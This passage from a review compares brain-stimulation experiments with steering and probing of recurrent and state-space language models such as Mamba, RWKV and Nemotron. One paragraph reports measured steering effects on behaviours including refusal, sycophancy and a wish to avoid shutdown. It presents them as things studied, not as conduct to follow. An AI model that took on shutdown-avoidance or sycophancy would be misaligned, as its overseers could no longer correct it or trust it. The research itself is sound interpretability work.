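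The two directions coincide if the connections are symmetric, meaning that the two units affect each other equally. Otherwise they usually differ. A mode is a direction in which a push may change size from step to step but does not turn. Mathematicians call a matrix non-normal if its modes are not at right angles. In the example, the modes are (1, 0), where a push keeps its size, and (1, −1), where it halves at each step. The angle between them is 45 degrees, so the matrix is non-normal.

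### Pushing again at every step

Experimenters often stimulate with a train of pulses, and AI researchers usually add a steering vector at every token. Suppose each push has size 1 and lies along a mode that multiplies a disturbance by a at every step, where a is between 0 and 1. After n pushes, the total is

1 + a + a² + … + aⁿ⁻¹ = (1 − aⁿ)/(1 − a),

which approaches 1/(1 − a). It levels off there because each step then loses exactly as much as the new push adds.

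With a = 0.5 the total approaches 2, with a = 0.9 it approaches 10, and with a = 0.99 it approaches 100. If a = 1, nothing fades, so the total grows by 1 at every step. A push that works well once can therefore be far too strong when repeated. This matters for researchers who repeatedly steer Mamba's recurrent state, as the next section describes.

A short test may not show whether the total will level off. After ten steps, it is 9.6 with a = 0.99, where it will eventually level off, and 10 with a = 1, where it will keep growing.

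### On and off the manifold

Many patterns of activity that an experimenter could impose on a circuit never occur naturally. Jazayeri and Afraz use the term intrinsic manifold for the patterns that a group of neurons produces during a task. An on-manifold perturbation moves the neural state to another of these patterns, and an off-manifold perturbation moves it to a pattern that the neurons don't normally produce.

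Suppose two neurons always have equal firing rates, so the manifold is the line of states (5, 5), (6, 6) and so on. Adding (2, 2) keeps the state on the manifold, and adding (2, −2) takes it off. Stimulating only the first neuron adds (2, 0), which is the sum of an on-manifold push (1, 1) and an off-manifold push (1, −1).

Jazayeri and Afraz compare neurons to the atoms of a cogwheel in a clock. To learn what the cogwheel does, one should turn it as a whole, without moving its atoms relative to one another. They note that the comparison is limited because whether a perturbation is on-manifold depends on which neurons are studied. If two neurons change in a natural way but a third that normally varies with them stays the same, the combined state of all three is unnatural.

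With many neurons, a random push is almost entirely off-manifold. If the manifold has K dimensions and there are N neurons, on average a fraction K/N of the push's squared length lies within the manifold. For 10 dimensions and 1,000 neurons, that is 1% of the squared length, or about 10% of the length. Stimulation in MT largely avoids this problem because, given the area's columns, even a crude current produces a nearly natural pattern.

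The distinction affects what researchers can conclude when stimulation doesn't change behaviour. If an on-manifold push has no effect, either those neurons don't drive the behaviour or the experimenter needs to change others as well. An off-manifold push can also fail because the neurons never produce the imposed pattern on their own, even if they are essential to the behaviour. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore rank off-manifold failures among the least informative null results.

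Off-manifold pushes sometimes have useful effects. Stimulating the primary visual cortex produces phosphenes unlike anything people normally see, yet strong stimulation there makes monkeys look towards the corresponding place. More strangely, when researchers stimulated the human retina with spots of light about as wide as a single cone cell, people reported a wide range of colours, including some they had never experienced.

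Znamenskiy and Zador (2013) stimulated neurons in the auditory cortex of rats that were sorting sounds by pitch. Indiscriminate stimulation made the rats less accurate, but stimulating only the neurons that project to the striatum biased the rats' choices in the direction that those neurons' preferred frequencies predicted.

Timing complicates the definition of an on-manifold perturbation. Suppose that during a movement the neural state passes through A₁, A₂, A₃ and so on, and that stimulation moves it directly from A₃ to A₁₀. The jump is unnatural even though both patterns occur naturally. Jazayeri and Afraz therefore treat each moment as having its own manifold, so a fully on-manifold perturbation must produce the right pattern at the right time.

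They add that an experimenter doesn't always need to meet this standard. Long and Fee (2008) cooled a brain area that controls the timing of birdsong, which slowed the sequence of activity there without changing the patterns. The birds sang more slowly, but the song kept its overall structure.

### Patterns and sequences that monkeys cannot produce

A manifold found in neural recordings might reflect only what the animal was doing during the recording. If the connections between neurons impose the manifold, the animal should have trouble producing activity outside it, even when it has a reason to. Sadtler and colleagues (2014) tested this with a brain–computer interface.

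The experimenters first identified the manifold of a monkey's motor cortex, then changed the decoder. Some of the new decoders gave new meanings to patterns already within the manifold, so that a pattern that used to move the cursor up might now move it to the right. Others required patterns outside the manifold for good control. The monkeys could learn the first kind of decoder within hours but made much less progress with the second.

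In the example with two neurons that always fire equally, a monkey could control a cursor that moved with x₁ + x₂, even if the experimenter reversed its direction, but not one that moved with x₁ − x₂ unless the monkey learned to make the neurons fire at different rates. The experiment tested learning over hours, so it doesn't rule out monkeys acquiring new patterns with longer practice.

Oby and colleagues (2025) tested whether monkeys could reverse the order of their neural activity patterns. When the monkeys moved a cursor back and forth between two targets, their neural activity took a different path in each direction. The researchers then challenged them to produce one of these paths in reverse, with the cursor showing them how their activity was changing, but the monkeys could not do it.

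We would expect this if the circuit's connections largely determine which pattern follows which. Suppose A turns the state clockwise by a quarter turn at each step, so that (1, 0) becomes (0, −1). To go anticlockwise to (0, 1) instead, the population would need an input of (0, 2), twice as large as the state, and another input of that size at every later step.

In both experiments, the monkeys had to produce the activity themselves. An electrode or laser can force a population into a state that the animal could never reach on its own, but once the stimulation stops, the circuit's dynamics determine what happens next.

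### Recovery with help from the other hemisphere

Some circuits restore activity that an experimenter has removed. Li, Daie and colleagues (2016) studied the premotor cortex of mice, where activity indicates which movement the mouse is about to make. They used optogenetics to silence a large part of this area in one hemisphere while the mouse was preparing to move. The activity specific to the planned movement quickly returned once the silencing stopped, but not when they had silenced both hemispheres.

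The information must therefore have come back from the intact hemisphere. Jazayeri and Afraz report that silencing both hemispheres was more disruptive than silencing one, even after accounting for the volume of tissue silenced. The researchers also cut the corpus callosum, the fibres connecting the hemispheres, and found that each hemisphere could maintain its preparatory activity without the other. Each side thus holds a copy of the plan and can repair the copy on the other side.

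Connections that averaged the two hemispheres wouldn't achieve this. If each side represented the plan by a value of 10 and silencing reduced one side to 0, averaging would leave both at 5, weakening the intact side. To restore the full value, the circuit needs nonlinear dynamics, such as a few point attractors, which are states it returns to after a disturbance. With one attractor for each planned movement, a value of 5 could grow back to 10.

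Jazayeri and Afraz use an experiment that silenced an area in one hemisphere to illustrate the problem with off-manifold perturbations. The two hemispheres normally act together, so silencing only one produces an unnatural combination of activity, which the circuit corrects. The lack of a change in behaviour is therefore poor evidence that the area is irrelevant.

### A memory that survives stimulation

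Prefrontal cortex is similarly robust, but there changes in neural activity can persist without affecting the monkey's behavior. In *Robustness of working memory to prefrontal cortex microstimulation*, Soldado-Magraner, Minai and colleagues (2025) trained two monkeys to remember which of four places a target had flashed in and to look there after a delay of 1.25 to 2 seconds.

About half a second into the delay, the researchers passed current through one or two electrodes for 150 milliseconds. They varied the electrodes from trial to trial, using 21 stimulation patterns in one monkey and four in the other. This variety matters because a single ineffective pattern might have missed the relevant neurons.

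Stimulation strongly changed how much individual neurons' firing depended on the remembered location, but the monkeys remembered the location about as well as without stimulation. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues explain this by separating the population's activity into two sets of dimensions. Stimulation altered activity in the dimensions where the signal for a given location normally changes during the delay. It had little effect in the dimensions where that signal stays constant, and activity there recovered quickly.

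A brain area that reads only the constant signal would still get the right location, because the changes would lie in its null directions.

Another possible explanation is geometric. If the stable dimensions are few, current through an arbitrary electrode would mostly push activity along other dimensions, even if the circuit did nothing to protect the stable ones. The quick recovery in the stable dimensions is evidence that the circuit also corrects errors there, but only a push aimed along them would test how well it can correct a large error.

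The result also applies only to fairly weak and brief stimulation. The researchers chose currents too low to trigger eye movements. Stronger currents made one monkey break off trials more often, and currents above 300 microamperes could make the other monkey's eyes move. Soldado-Magraner and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which stimulating prefrontal cortex throughout the delay, or inactivating it with drugs, affected memory-guided behaviour. A circuit that corrects a brief perturbation may still fail to correct a continuous one, because new input keeps arriving before the effect of earlier input has faded.

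### Large changes that leave a reach unaffected

The most detailed account of how a circuit absorbs stimulation comes from a preprint on motor cortex by O'Shea, Duncker and colleagues (2022), *Direct neural perturbations reveal a dynamical mechanism for robust computation*. Recordings made during reaching had shown orderly, low-dimensional activity, but at least three kinds of circuit could produce it. They make different predictions about stimulation:

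- A reservoir network can generate many different patterns, of which a simple task uses only a few. Pushes in most directions should have complicated, long-lasting effects.
- In a subspace-structured network, only a few dimensions determine how activity develops. Pushes along those dimensions should last, and all others should fade.
- In a path-following network, input from other brain areas forces activity along a set path. Every local push should fade quickly.

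The researchers first used optogenetics in two monkeys, exciting neurons in motor and premotor cortex with 200-millisecond pulses of light at various times before and during reaches. The light strongly changed the firing of neurons up to 2 millimetres away and moved the neural state further than the distance between any two states that normally occurred in the task.

Despite this, the monkeys' reaches were the same. The only behavioural effect was a modest delay in starting to move when the light hit premotor cortex just as the monkey received the go signal. The change in neural activity faded rapidly after the light went off. During stimulation, the light added the same change to every neural state, so the differences between the states for different reaches stayed intact.

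This counts against the reservoir network, but it is also hard to explain with the subspace-structured one. Much of the change lay in the dimensions where activity varied most during normal reaches. If activity in those dimensions determined the movement, the change should have lasted and affected the reach. A linear model fitted to trials without stimulation predicted that the change would fade slowly.

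O'Shea and colleagues conclude that the dimensions with the most activity differ from those that govern how activity develops. They call the first set the task activity space and the second the task dynamics space. The two-unit example shows how the two can differ. The push (1, −1) changes unit 1, where the stored value appears, as much as the push (1, 0) does, but it disappears because it has no component along the selection vector.

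The balance between excitatory and inhibitory neurons may explain why cortex behaves this way. Suppose one excitatory unit E and one inhibitory unit I both receive an input of 5 × (E − I) at each step. Light raises E by 1, so the push is (1, 0). One step later it has grown to (5, 5), about seven times its original length, because both units receive the extra excitation. After another step it is (0, 0), because the excitation and inhibition cancel.

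The researchers built this principle into artificial networks of 1,500 to 2,500 linear units. They gave the task dynamics space 1% as many dimensions as there were units, and fitted the networks only to trials without stimulation. When they then excited random groups of excitatory units, the response was large and overlapped with the task activity space but decayed quickly, as in the monkeys. A random perturbation has only about √0.01 = 10% of its length in the task dynamics space, so little of it could last.

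An ordinary linear model could also reproduce the fast decay, but only if the researchers fitted it to the stimulated trials. Even then, it predicted a slow decay again when they shuffled how strongly the light affected each neuron. The balanced network is the better explanation because it produced the fast decay under random patterns of stimulation without this fitting.

Because the effects all faded quickly, path-following could still explain these results. To test this, the researchers needed a perturbation that did reach the task dynamics space, so they used microstimulation, which can change movements. In two other monkeys, current applied during a reach visibly deflected the hand in some sessions, mostly when the electrode was in primary motor cortex. The neural effects lasted longer and were more complicated than those of light, which is hard to explain with a path-following network.

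Unlike the light, the current distorted the arrangement of the neural states that represent different reaches. The more it distorted the states in the task dynamics space, the more it changed the movement. O'Shea and colleagues infer that stimulation changes a reach only to the extent that it changes activity in this small subspace.

The inference fits the data well but hasn't been tested directly. The experimenters randomised the current but didn't choose how its effect on the subspace varied, so by the rule of Jazayeri and Afraz given earlier, the link between the subspace and the movement is still a correlation. A direct test would compare reaches after equally strong perturbations aimed into the subspace and outside it. The light and the current also differed in which cells they activated and which monkeys received them, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the role of the subspace either.

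### Pulses that add up along a line

In the hypothalamus, researchers have aimed perturbations both along a slow dimension and away from it. In *Causal evidence of a line attractor encoding an affective state*, Vinograd, Nair and colleagues (2024) studied neurons that help control aggression in male mice. Earlier recordings had suggested that these neurons' activity forms a line attractor, a line of nearly stable states where position reflects how aggressive the mouse is. Such a line would let the population hold a level of aggression after its cause has gone.

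Holographic stimulation requires the mouse's head to be fixed in place, which prevents it from fighting. The researchers therefore had the mice watch an aggressive mouse attack submissive intruders behind a perforated screen. To check that watching was a reasonable substitute for fighting, they recorded from freely moving mice that did both. About 70% of the neurons that contributed to the line attractor were the same during watching and fighting.

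The stimulation experiment had four steps:

1. Film the neurons while the mouse watches the attacks.
2. Fit a model that summarises the population's activity in two dimensions, a slow one (x₁) that runs along the line attractor and a faster one (x₂) at right angles to it.
3. Remove the other mice, so that nothing the mouse sees can sustain the activity.
4. Stimulate five of the neurons that contribute most to one dimension, with 2-second bursts of light separated by 20 seconds.

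When the researchers stimulated x₁ neurons in eight mice, activity along the line rose with each burst, then declined so slowly that it was still elevated when the next burst came, and the effects added up. When they stimulated x₂ neurons in seven mice, activity jumped during each burst and then returned to its earlier level. Stimulating randomly chosen neurons that contributed to neither dimension did not change activity along either dimension.

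They also stimulated x₂ neurons after x₁ bursts had moved activity up the line. This pushed activity off to the side, and it then returned to where the x₁ bursts had left it, not to the original baseline. This is strong evidence for a line attractor, because activity in a circuit with a single resting state would have gone back to that state. It also shows that the x₂ push had little component along the selection vector. In the two-unit example, by contrast, the push (0, 1) moves activity off the line, and activity returns to the line at a different point.

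The line is only approximately stable. The slow dimension had time constants of roughly 50 to 200 seconds, where a time constant is the time activity takes to fall to 37% of its initial value. With a time constant of 100 seconds, 82% of a push remains after 20 seconds, 55% after a minute and 5% after five minutes.

If about 80% of the effect survives from one burst to the next, then by the formula for repeated pushes, the total after three bursts should be 1 + 0.8 + 0.64 = 2.44 times the effect of one, and more bursts should raise it towards 1/(1 − 0.8) = 5. In the mice, activity stopped increasing after the third burst. Vinograd and colleagues take this as a sign that the line has an end. A faster leak would also explain some of the levelling off, since with a time constant of 50 seconds the total could never exceed about three times the effect of one burst.

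### Where the persistence comes from

Activity still built up from burst to burst in the remaining x₁ neurons when the researchers excluded the five targets and every neuron within 50 micrometres of them, which the light might have activated by accident. They ran this check because they had chosen x₁ neurons for their contribution to the slow dimension, so the slow decay might have been a property of the stimulated cells rather than the network.

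Stimulating even a single x₁ neuron raised activity in other x₁ neurons but had little effect on x₂ neurons. In about 36% of x₁ pairs, the influence was stronger than in any pair of an x₁ and an x₂ neuron. Across the eight mice, the stronger these influences were, the more slowly activity decayed after the mouse had watched a fight, and differences in their strength accounted for 87% of the variation in decay time. Their strength was unrelated to how fast activity rose when an intruder appeared, which suggests that input from outside the area drives the rise.

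Recurrent connections can make a network's activity last much longer than a signal at a single synapse. In the purely excitatory version of Vinograd and colleagues' network model, the network's time constant is

τ_network = τ_synapse / |1 − λ|,

where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the connection matrix, and measures how much of its own activity the network feeds back to itself. This is the factor 1/(1 − a) again, with feedback from the network acting as the repeated push.

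If the synaptic signals last 0.1 seconds, λ has to be 0.999 to give a time constant of 100 seconds. Raising λ to 0.9995 doubles the time constant, and above 1 the activity grows out of control. If the signals last 20 seconds, λ only has to be 0.8, and raising it by the same 0.0005 makes almost no difference. Slow signals, such as those of neuropeptides, would therefore make the line attractor much less sensitive to the strength of the connections.

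In their simulations, Vinograd and colleagues could reproduce the long decay times and the density of connections seen in the mice only by combining slow signals with fast inhibition. This supports slow transmission but doesn't establish it, because they didn't measure how long the synaptic signals lasted in this experiment.

The stimulation didn't visibly change the mice's behavior. Their heads were fixed and no opponent was present, so they had little chance to show aggression. The experiment therefore shows that a push along the line persists in neural activity, but not that it makes a mouse more aggressive. Earlier work had found that reactivating neurons in this area that respond when a mouse watches aggression can trigger attacks. Nobody has yet shown that an attack becomes more likely in proportion to how far stimulation moves activity along the line.

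The same part of the hypothalamus seems to contain a line attractor related to mating in female mice. In *Encoding of female mating dynamics by a hypothalamic line attractor*, Liu, Nair and colleagues (2024) recorded from freely moving females and found a slow dimension with an average time constant of 111 seconds, compared with 25 seconds for the next slowest. Activity along it rose as mating progressed and was higher in more receptive females. When the researchers briefly inhibited the area in three mice, activity left the line and then returned to the nearest point on it.

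This line attractor disappeared during the non-receptive phases of the females' reproductive cycle, and it depended on hormones. If a push along the line lasts only while the attractor exists, stimulating the same neurons in the same animal could have a lasting effect on one day and a brief one a few days later.

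## Probing and steering artificial recurrent networks

Researchers were reading and altering the states of recurrent language networks before transformers became standard. More recent experiments on state-space models suggest that it is fairly easy to make such a model output a chosen word, but much harder to make it reason with the corresponding concept.

### Sentiment units and sentence vectors

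In 2017, Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character of Amazon product reviews. They found a single unit whose activity tracked whether a review was positive or negative, although they had not trained the network to classify reviews. When they fixed this same unit at a high or low value, the network generated positive or negative reviews.

Two years later, Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained recurrent networks to classify reviews and found approximate line attractors in them. Positive and negative words pushed the network's state in opposite directions along the line, so the state's position kept a running total. Experimenters had to stimulate neurons to test for a line attractor in the mouse hypothalamus, but these researchers could analyse the network's equations.

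Steering vectors for language models also began in recurrent networks. Subramani (2026), in *Harnessing the Latent Space*, looks back on experiments from 2019 with LSTMs, the recurrent networks then standard for language. He and his colleagues trained an LSTM on 50 million news sentences and froze its weights. For each test sentence, they then searched for a vector z that would make the network produce exactly that sentence. They added z to the previous state at every step:

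h(t) = f(h(t−1) + z, x(t)).

Adding the vector repeatedly kept its information from fading, which might have happened if it had been added only once. In the largest network, with 1,024 units per layer, the method reproduced at least 99% of tokens correctly.

The researchers also tried random strings, and the vectors could make the network reproduce up to 28 random tokens almost perfectly. A vector found by optimisation can therefore carry the whole message itself, without activating anything meaningful the network has learned. Ordinary sentences were easier to recover than random strings of the same length, which suggests that the network's knowledge of language helped with those.

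### Changing a plan in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but can't pull them, so a careless push can make a level impossible to solve. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) examines a recurrent network that learned the game by trial and error, with no built-in planning procedure. The researchers trained linear probes to predict how the agent would later move through each square of the board and which way it would push any box there. These predictions formed a map of the agent's plan.

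They then added the probes' directions to the network's state at chosen squares, which changed the agent's route. Taufeeque and colleagues had reported in 2024 that they could control a similar agent's later actions by using probes to alter its state. These results go beyond decoding, because changing the decoded activity also changed the behaviour.

The network's design made it unusually easy to find where to intervene, because its units form a grid that matches the board. A researcher who wants to change the plan at one square knows which units to change. The columns in MT give experimenters a similar advantage, but a language model's recurrent state has no such spatial layout.

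### A code with no fixed direction

A linear probe can only find a variable that corresponds to a direction in the space of activity. *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024) describes networks that don't encode variables this way. The researchers trained GRUs, another type of recurrent network, to memorise a sequence of tokens and repeat it. The smallest networks, with 48 or 64 units, used magnitude instead of direction to represent the token at each position. The researchers compare this code to the layers of an onion.

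In a simplified version, a network stores two symbols, each +1 or −1, as the single number s = 2 × first + second.

| Stored symbols | s | s after adding 2 | Symbols now stored |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1, +1 | 3 | 5 | None that the code defines |
| +1, −1 | 1 | 3 | +1, +1 |
| −1, +1 | −1 | 1 | +1, −1 |
| −1, −1 | −3 | −1 | −1, +1 |

The sign of s gives the first symbol, but no single threshold on s gives the second, because the second is positive when s is 3 or −1 and negative when s is 1 or −3. The network can still recover the second symbol by reading the first and subtracting twice its value from s.

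Steering is also unreliable with such a code. If the second symbol is −1, adding 2 changes it to +1, as intended. But if the symbols are −1 and +1, adding 2 changes both.

Networks with 128 or more units learned to store the tokens in separate linear subspaces, one for each position. Language models are far larger, which is some reason for optimism about linear methods. However, the larger networks' representations were also compatible with the onion mechanism, and a researcher who tests only linear directions would not discover a nonlinear code.

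### Tools built for transformers

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, lists several questions about recurrent models that work on transformers leaves open. These include how the recurrent state stores information and how to trace a cause across many updates. Paulo and colleagues made an early, broad attempt to find out which transformer methods also work on recurrent models. They tested three methods on Mamba and on RWKV, a recurrent language model based on a simplified form of attention.

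The steering experiments used multiple-choice questions about seven behaviours, such as refusal, sycophancy and a wish to avoid being shut down. Steering through the residual stream changed the probability of a behaviour by at most 0.15 in a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, compared with 0.20 in a transformer of similar size trained on the same text. It had almost no effect on some behaviours, including sycophancy. These figures come from whichever layer worked best, so they are upper estimates for a layer chosen in advance.

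Paulo and colleagues could also steer through the recurrent state. Steering the state and the residual stream together had a slightly larger effect than steering either alone, but a smaller one than the two effects added together. They suggest that this is because a change to the residual stream already alters the state.

State steering could also change the style of longer texts. A vector built from instructions to write in French and in English made RWKV tell a story about dogs in French. With a vector for text-message style, the model wrote a chatty message at strength 1 but only "U ok?" at strength 2. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often the method works.

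The second method, the tuned lens, builds on the logit lens. A language model converts the final layer's activity into a score for every word in its vocabulary. The logit lens applies the same conversion to an earlier layer to estimate what the model would predict if it stopped there. The tuned lens first applies a trained linear correction, because earlier layers may represent the same information differently. It gave better predictions than the logit lens in Mamba and RWKV, as it does in transformers. Its predictions also improved steadily from layer to layer.

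For the third test, the researchers trained models to answer correctly when a prompt mentioned Alice and incorrectly when it mentioned Bob. They fitted probes to the activity on easy Alice questions, then checked whether the probes could identify the correct answers to hard Bob questions. They measured success by the probability that a true statement scores higher than a false one, the same calculation neuroscientists use for choice probability. A probe based on the difference between two averages scored 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in the transformer, where 0.5 is chance.

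Performance varied widely by subject. In Mamba, this probe scored 0.98 on questions about sentiment but 0.49 on modular addition. The model barely beat chance at modular addition even when Alice's name was the cue to answer correctly, so it may have had little knowledge for the probe to detect.

Although Mamba is recurrent, the probes and both lenses used its residual stream, which transformers also have. Paulo and colleagues point out that the tuned lens depends only on the residual stream, so its success doesn't show whether the recurrent state is readable. Of their experiments, only state steering tested the recurrent state directly.

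*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) found that even in the residual stream, a readable concept may be impossible to steer. In a small transformer, a trained probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at the early layers had no effect. A better predictor of steering was how often the logit lens already ranked the right word first. Across 24 pairs of concepts in five transformers, this measure correlated with the best steering effect at 0.86 to 0.91. Part of the correlation came from concepts that scored near zero on both, and without them it was only about 0.5 in two of the smaller models.

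According to Billa, a steering vector works when the model's output stage converts it into a higher score for the desired word. A probe can use any difference between two sets of activity, including differences that do not affect the output stage's scores. Billa also applied the logit lens to Mamba and RWKV and saw concepts emerge late in the network, as in transformers, but did not try steering these models.

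### What Mamba keeps in its recurrent state

Wang and Reid examined the recurrent state much more thoroughly in September 2026. They studied three generations of Mamba and Nemotron-3.5, a hybrid that also contains attention layers. In simplified form, each Mamba layer follows two equations:

s(t) = A(t)s(t−1) + B(t)x(t)

y(t) = C(t)s(t) + D(t)x(t).

The first equation is the familiar linear update, where s(t) is the recurrent state and x(t) is the layer's input at the current token. In the second, y(t) is the output that the layer processes further and adds to the residual stream. The matrix C(t) sets which parts of the state affect that output, and D(t) lets the input affect it directly.

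The matrices can depend on the current token, so how long a perturbation lasts depends on the text that follows. If the state were a single number and three tokens each kept 90% of it, 73% of a perturbation would remain, but only 8% would remain if one of those tokens kept 10% instead. Information can also stay in the state without affecting the output until a later token's C(t) reads it out, much as preparatory activity in motor cortex leaves the muscles still until the movement starts.

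To read both the residual stream and the state, Wang and Reid used a Jacobian lens, a method that Gurnee and colleagues had developed for transformers earlier in 2026. It works as follows:

1. Run the model on a passage, and calculate how a tiny change in each number at a given layer would change the final layer's activity, at the same token and at later ones.
2. Average the results over 1,000 passages from Wikipedia. This gives a matrix J, the average derivative of the final activity with respect to the activity at that layer.
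3. Multiply the activity to be read by J, to estimate what it contributes to the final layer.
4. Apply the model's own output stage, and rank the words by their scores.

The lens does not need examples labelled with concepts. Researchers can also use it in reverse to find the direction that would most raise a given word's score, and Wang and Reid used such directions for steering.

Averaging can hide effects that depend on context. If raising a number by 1 raises the score of "Seattle" by 3 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 3 in the other half, the average is zero, and the lens misses an effect that is large in every context. In Mamba-2's residual stream, derivatives from different passages had little in common at the first layer, where their average cosine similarity was 0.03, but this rose to 0.54 near the end of the network.

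One version of the lens for the recurrent state includes effects that pass through later states, while another includes only the effect on the layer's current output. This difference resembles that between a selection vector and the direction in which a circuit stores a value.

Wang and Reid tested the lens on problems with a known intermediate step. For example, to complete "The US state where the Space Needle is located shares its northern border with", a model may first have to identify Seattle, which the prompt doesn't mention. The researchers recorded the best rank the expected word reached at any layer and converted the ranks into a score between 0 and 1. The score would be 1 if every expected word ranked first, about 0.5 if every one ranked tenth, and 0 if none reached the top hundred.

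| Type of problem, Mamba-2 | Residual stream | Recurrent state | Both combined | State with its entries shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several steps of reasoning | 0.475 | 0.557 | 0.679 | 0.021 |
| Several languages | 0.362 | 0.615 | 0.647 | 0.056 |
| Arithmetic | 0.460 | 0.795 | 0.807 | 0.164 |
| Poetry | 0.029 | 0.101 | 0.114 | 0.049 |
| Association | 0.058 | 0.237 | 0.231 | 0.022 |
| Correcting typing errors | 0.303 | 0.706 | 0.714 | 0.040 |

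The arithmetic scores are consistent with the right word typically ranking about third when read from the state and about twelfth when read from the residual stream. Part of this gap arises because the Jacobian lens reads the residual stream rather poorly, as the tuned lens scored 0.666 on arithmetic from the same stream. The state still scored higher than the logit and tuned lenses on all six types of problem.

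The pattern was similar in the other Mamba models. Reading the state beat reading the residual stream with the Jacobian lens on at least four of the six problem types, and combining the two beat it on at least five. This is good evidence for linear readout from a recurrent state, and it doesn't rely on the residual stream, which Mamba shares with transformers.

The state also kept some concepts readable for longer than the residual stream did. In the Space Needle example, Seattle ranked first in one layer's state from the end of the word "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the residual stream, Seattle fell out of the top hundred at every layer while the model processed "its northern border", then returned to first place. By contrast, when the model inferred that emerald is the birthstone for May, "May" became readable in the residual stream but never entered the state's top hundred.

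To measure persistence more systematically, the researchers gave the models lists of 80 words and counted how many earlier words the lens still ranked in its top five at some layer. Near the end of the list, the lens recovered 7.5 such words from the state of Mamba-1, 6.7 from Mamba-2 and 5.9 from Mamba-3, compared with 2.1 from the residual stream of Pythia, a transformer of similar size. The models did not have to recall the list, so these counts do not measure how much the models can remember. A transformer can also look up earlier tokens through attention, which this comparison leaves out.

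### Making the model say another word

Wang and Reid next tried to change the models' outputs. In one example, Mamba-1 was prompted to name a country and produced "Canada". The researchers edited its activity to replace Canada with Brazil, which had been the twentieth most likely answer. They counted an edit as successful if the target word entered the top five most likely answers.

They compared two ways of making the edit. Let a be the direction for the original word and b the direction for the target, each of length 1. An earlier method, coordinate exchange, swaps the amounts of a and b in the activity. The new method, sign-guarded steering, always pushes away from a and towards b:

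x′ = x + |x·a|(b − a).

The two can disagree when the activity along a is negative. Take a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 1).

| Activity before the edit | After exchange | After sign-guarded steering |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) | (1, 3) | (0, 4) |
| (−3, 1) | (1, −3) | (−6, 4) |

In the second row, exchange lowers the activity along the target direction from 1 to −3, while sign-guarded steering raises it to 4.

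In Mamba-2, exchange succeeded on 114 of 335 trials and sign-guarded steering on 333 when the researchers edited both the residual stream and the state. When they edited only the state, exchange succeeded once and sign-guarded steering 258 times. Random changes of the same size to the state never succeeded, and neither did reversing the sign-guarded edits, so the direction of the edit mattered.

The size of the edits also mattered, and Wang and Reid did not match it between the two methods. They edited every token of the prompt at half of the model's layers, so changes to the state could build up from one token to the next. When they limited state edits in Mamba-2 to a small fixed relative size at each site, the number of successes fell from 258 to 49. The target's rank still improved on 332 of the 335 trials, so the small edits nearly always helped but were usually too weak to succeed.

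### Making it use another concept

An edit can change the model's next word without making the model reason with the new concept. Wang and Reid tested whether the model could reason with it by using two-hop questions, which require the model to identify something and then give a fact about it. If the question concerns Einstein's first name and the researchers replace Einstein with Newton, the right answer is "Isaac". If the model says "Newton", the edit has changed its output without changing its reasoning in the intended way.

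The table gives success rates for sign-guarded steering in both tests.

| Model | Target word in top five, state only | Target word in top five, state and residual stream | New two-hop answer, state only | New two-hop answer, state and residual stream |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 65% | 96% | 1 of 90 | 4 of 90 |
| Mamba-2 | 77% | 99% | 2 of 90 | 6 of 90 |
| Mamba-3 | 91% | 93% | 16 of 90 | 0 of 90 |
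| Nemotron-3.5 | 79% | 100% | 5 of 90 | 1 of 90 |

When the researchers edited both the state and the residual stream, the models often output the inserted concept itself. Mamba-3 did so on 74 of the 90 questions. In one question about an animal's nose, the researchers replaced the elephant with a snake. Editing only the state led Mamba-3 to produce the intended answer, "tongue", while editing the residual stream as well led it to produce "snake".

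The 16 successes in Mamba-3 are the best evidence from sign-guarded steering that editing only the recurrent state can redirect a model's reasoning. The model gave one of those 16 answers even without an edit, and random state edits produced only one success per run. A success rate of 16 out of 90 is still low, but 90 successes would be too much to expect, since the unedited model answered only 27 of the original questions correctly.

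With an older method that lacks the sign guard, editing both places in Mamba-3 gave 14 successes, compared with 12 from editing only the state, so adding a second edit doesn't always do harm. The same method worked best in Nemotron-3.5, where editing both places gave 31 successes, 29 of them from the 49 questions that the model had originally answered correctly. In this hybrid model, the successes depended on the residual stream rather than the recurrent state, since editing the residual stream alone also gave 31 and editing only the state gave none. The method that best changes the reasoning is therefore different from the one that most reliably changes the next word.

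Deleting concepts from Mamba-2's state had even less effect. At each layer and token, Wang and Reid removed up to ten of the lens directions that best described the state's content. The model kept all 37 of its originally correct answers. Those answers may not have depended on the information the lens found, or the model may also have had that information elsewhere.

In the residual stream, by contrast, a single number accounted for 85% of the squared length of the activity on average, and removing it left none of the 37 answers correct. This doesn't show that the number represents anything in particular, just as removing a transistor from a radio doesn't reveal the transistor's function.

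### Naming an inserted concept

Wang and Reid also inserted a concept unrelated to the prompt and tested whether the model could name it. They told the model that a researcher might insert a word into its activity, asked whether it detected one, and supplied the beginning of an affirmative answer, so the model only had to fill in the word. It succeeded if its most likely next token was the inserted word.

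| Model | Concept inserted into the state | Concept inserted into the residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 | 0 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-2 | 4 of 99 | 0 of 99 |
| Mamba-3 | 49 of 101 | 6 of 101 |
| Nemotron-3.5 | 93 of 99 | 0 of 99 |

In one trial, the researchers inserted "lightning" into Nemotron-3.5's state. The word rose from 25,338th place to first.

These results do not show that the models detected the insertion. The supplied answer already began with a yes, so the models could not report that they had detected nothing. The insertions were also large, at eight times the average size of the normal activity. The researchers inserted each concept along a direction chosen because it tends to raise the score of the corresponding word, so a model could output the word because the insertion made it more likely, without representing it as foreign. It is similarly unclear what a mouse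 experiences when it licks in response to stimulation of its visual cortex.

However, the insertion didn't always lead a model to name the content. It never did in Mamba-1, and it rarely worked through the residual stream in any of the four models. Content inserted into the states of Mamba-3 and Nemotron-3.5 was easier for the models to report, but the experiment can't identify the cause because the models differ in design, size and training. Nemotron-3.5 also has attention layers, and it uses about 3 billion of its 30 billion parameters at a time, while the pure Mamba models have between 1.5 and 2.8 billion in total. Larger or more extensively trained state-space models might behave differently.

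### Models that loop through their layers

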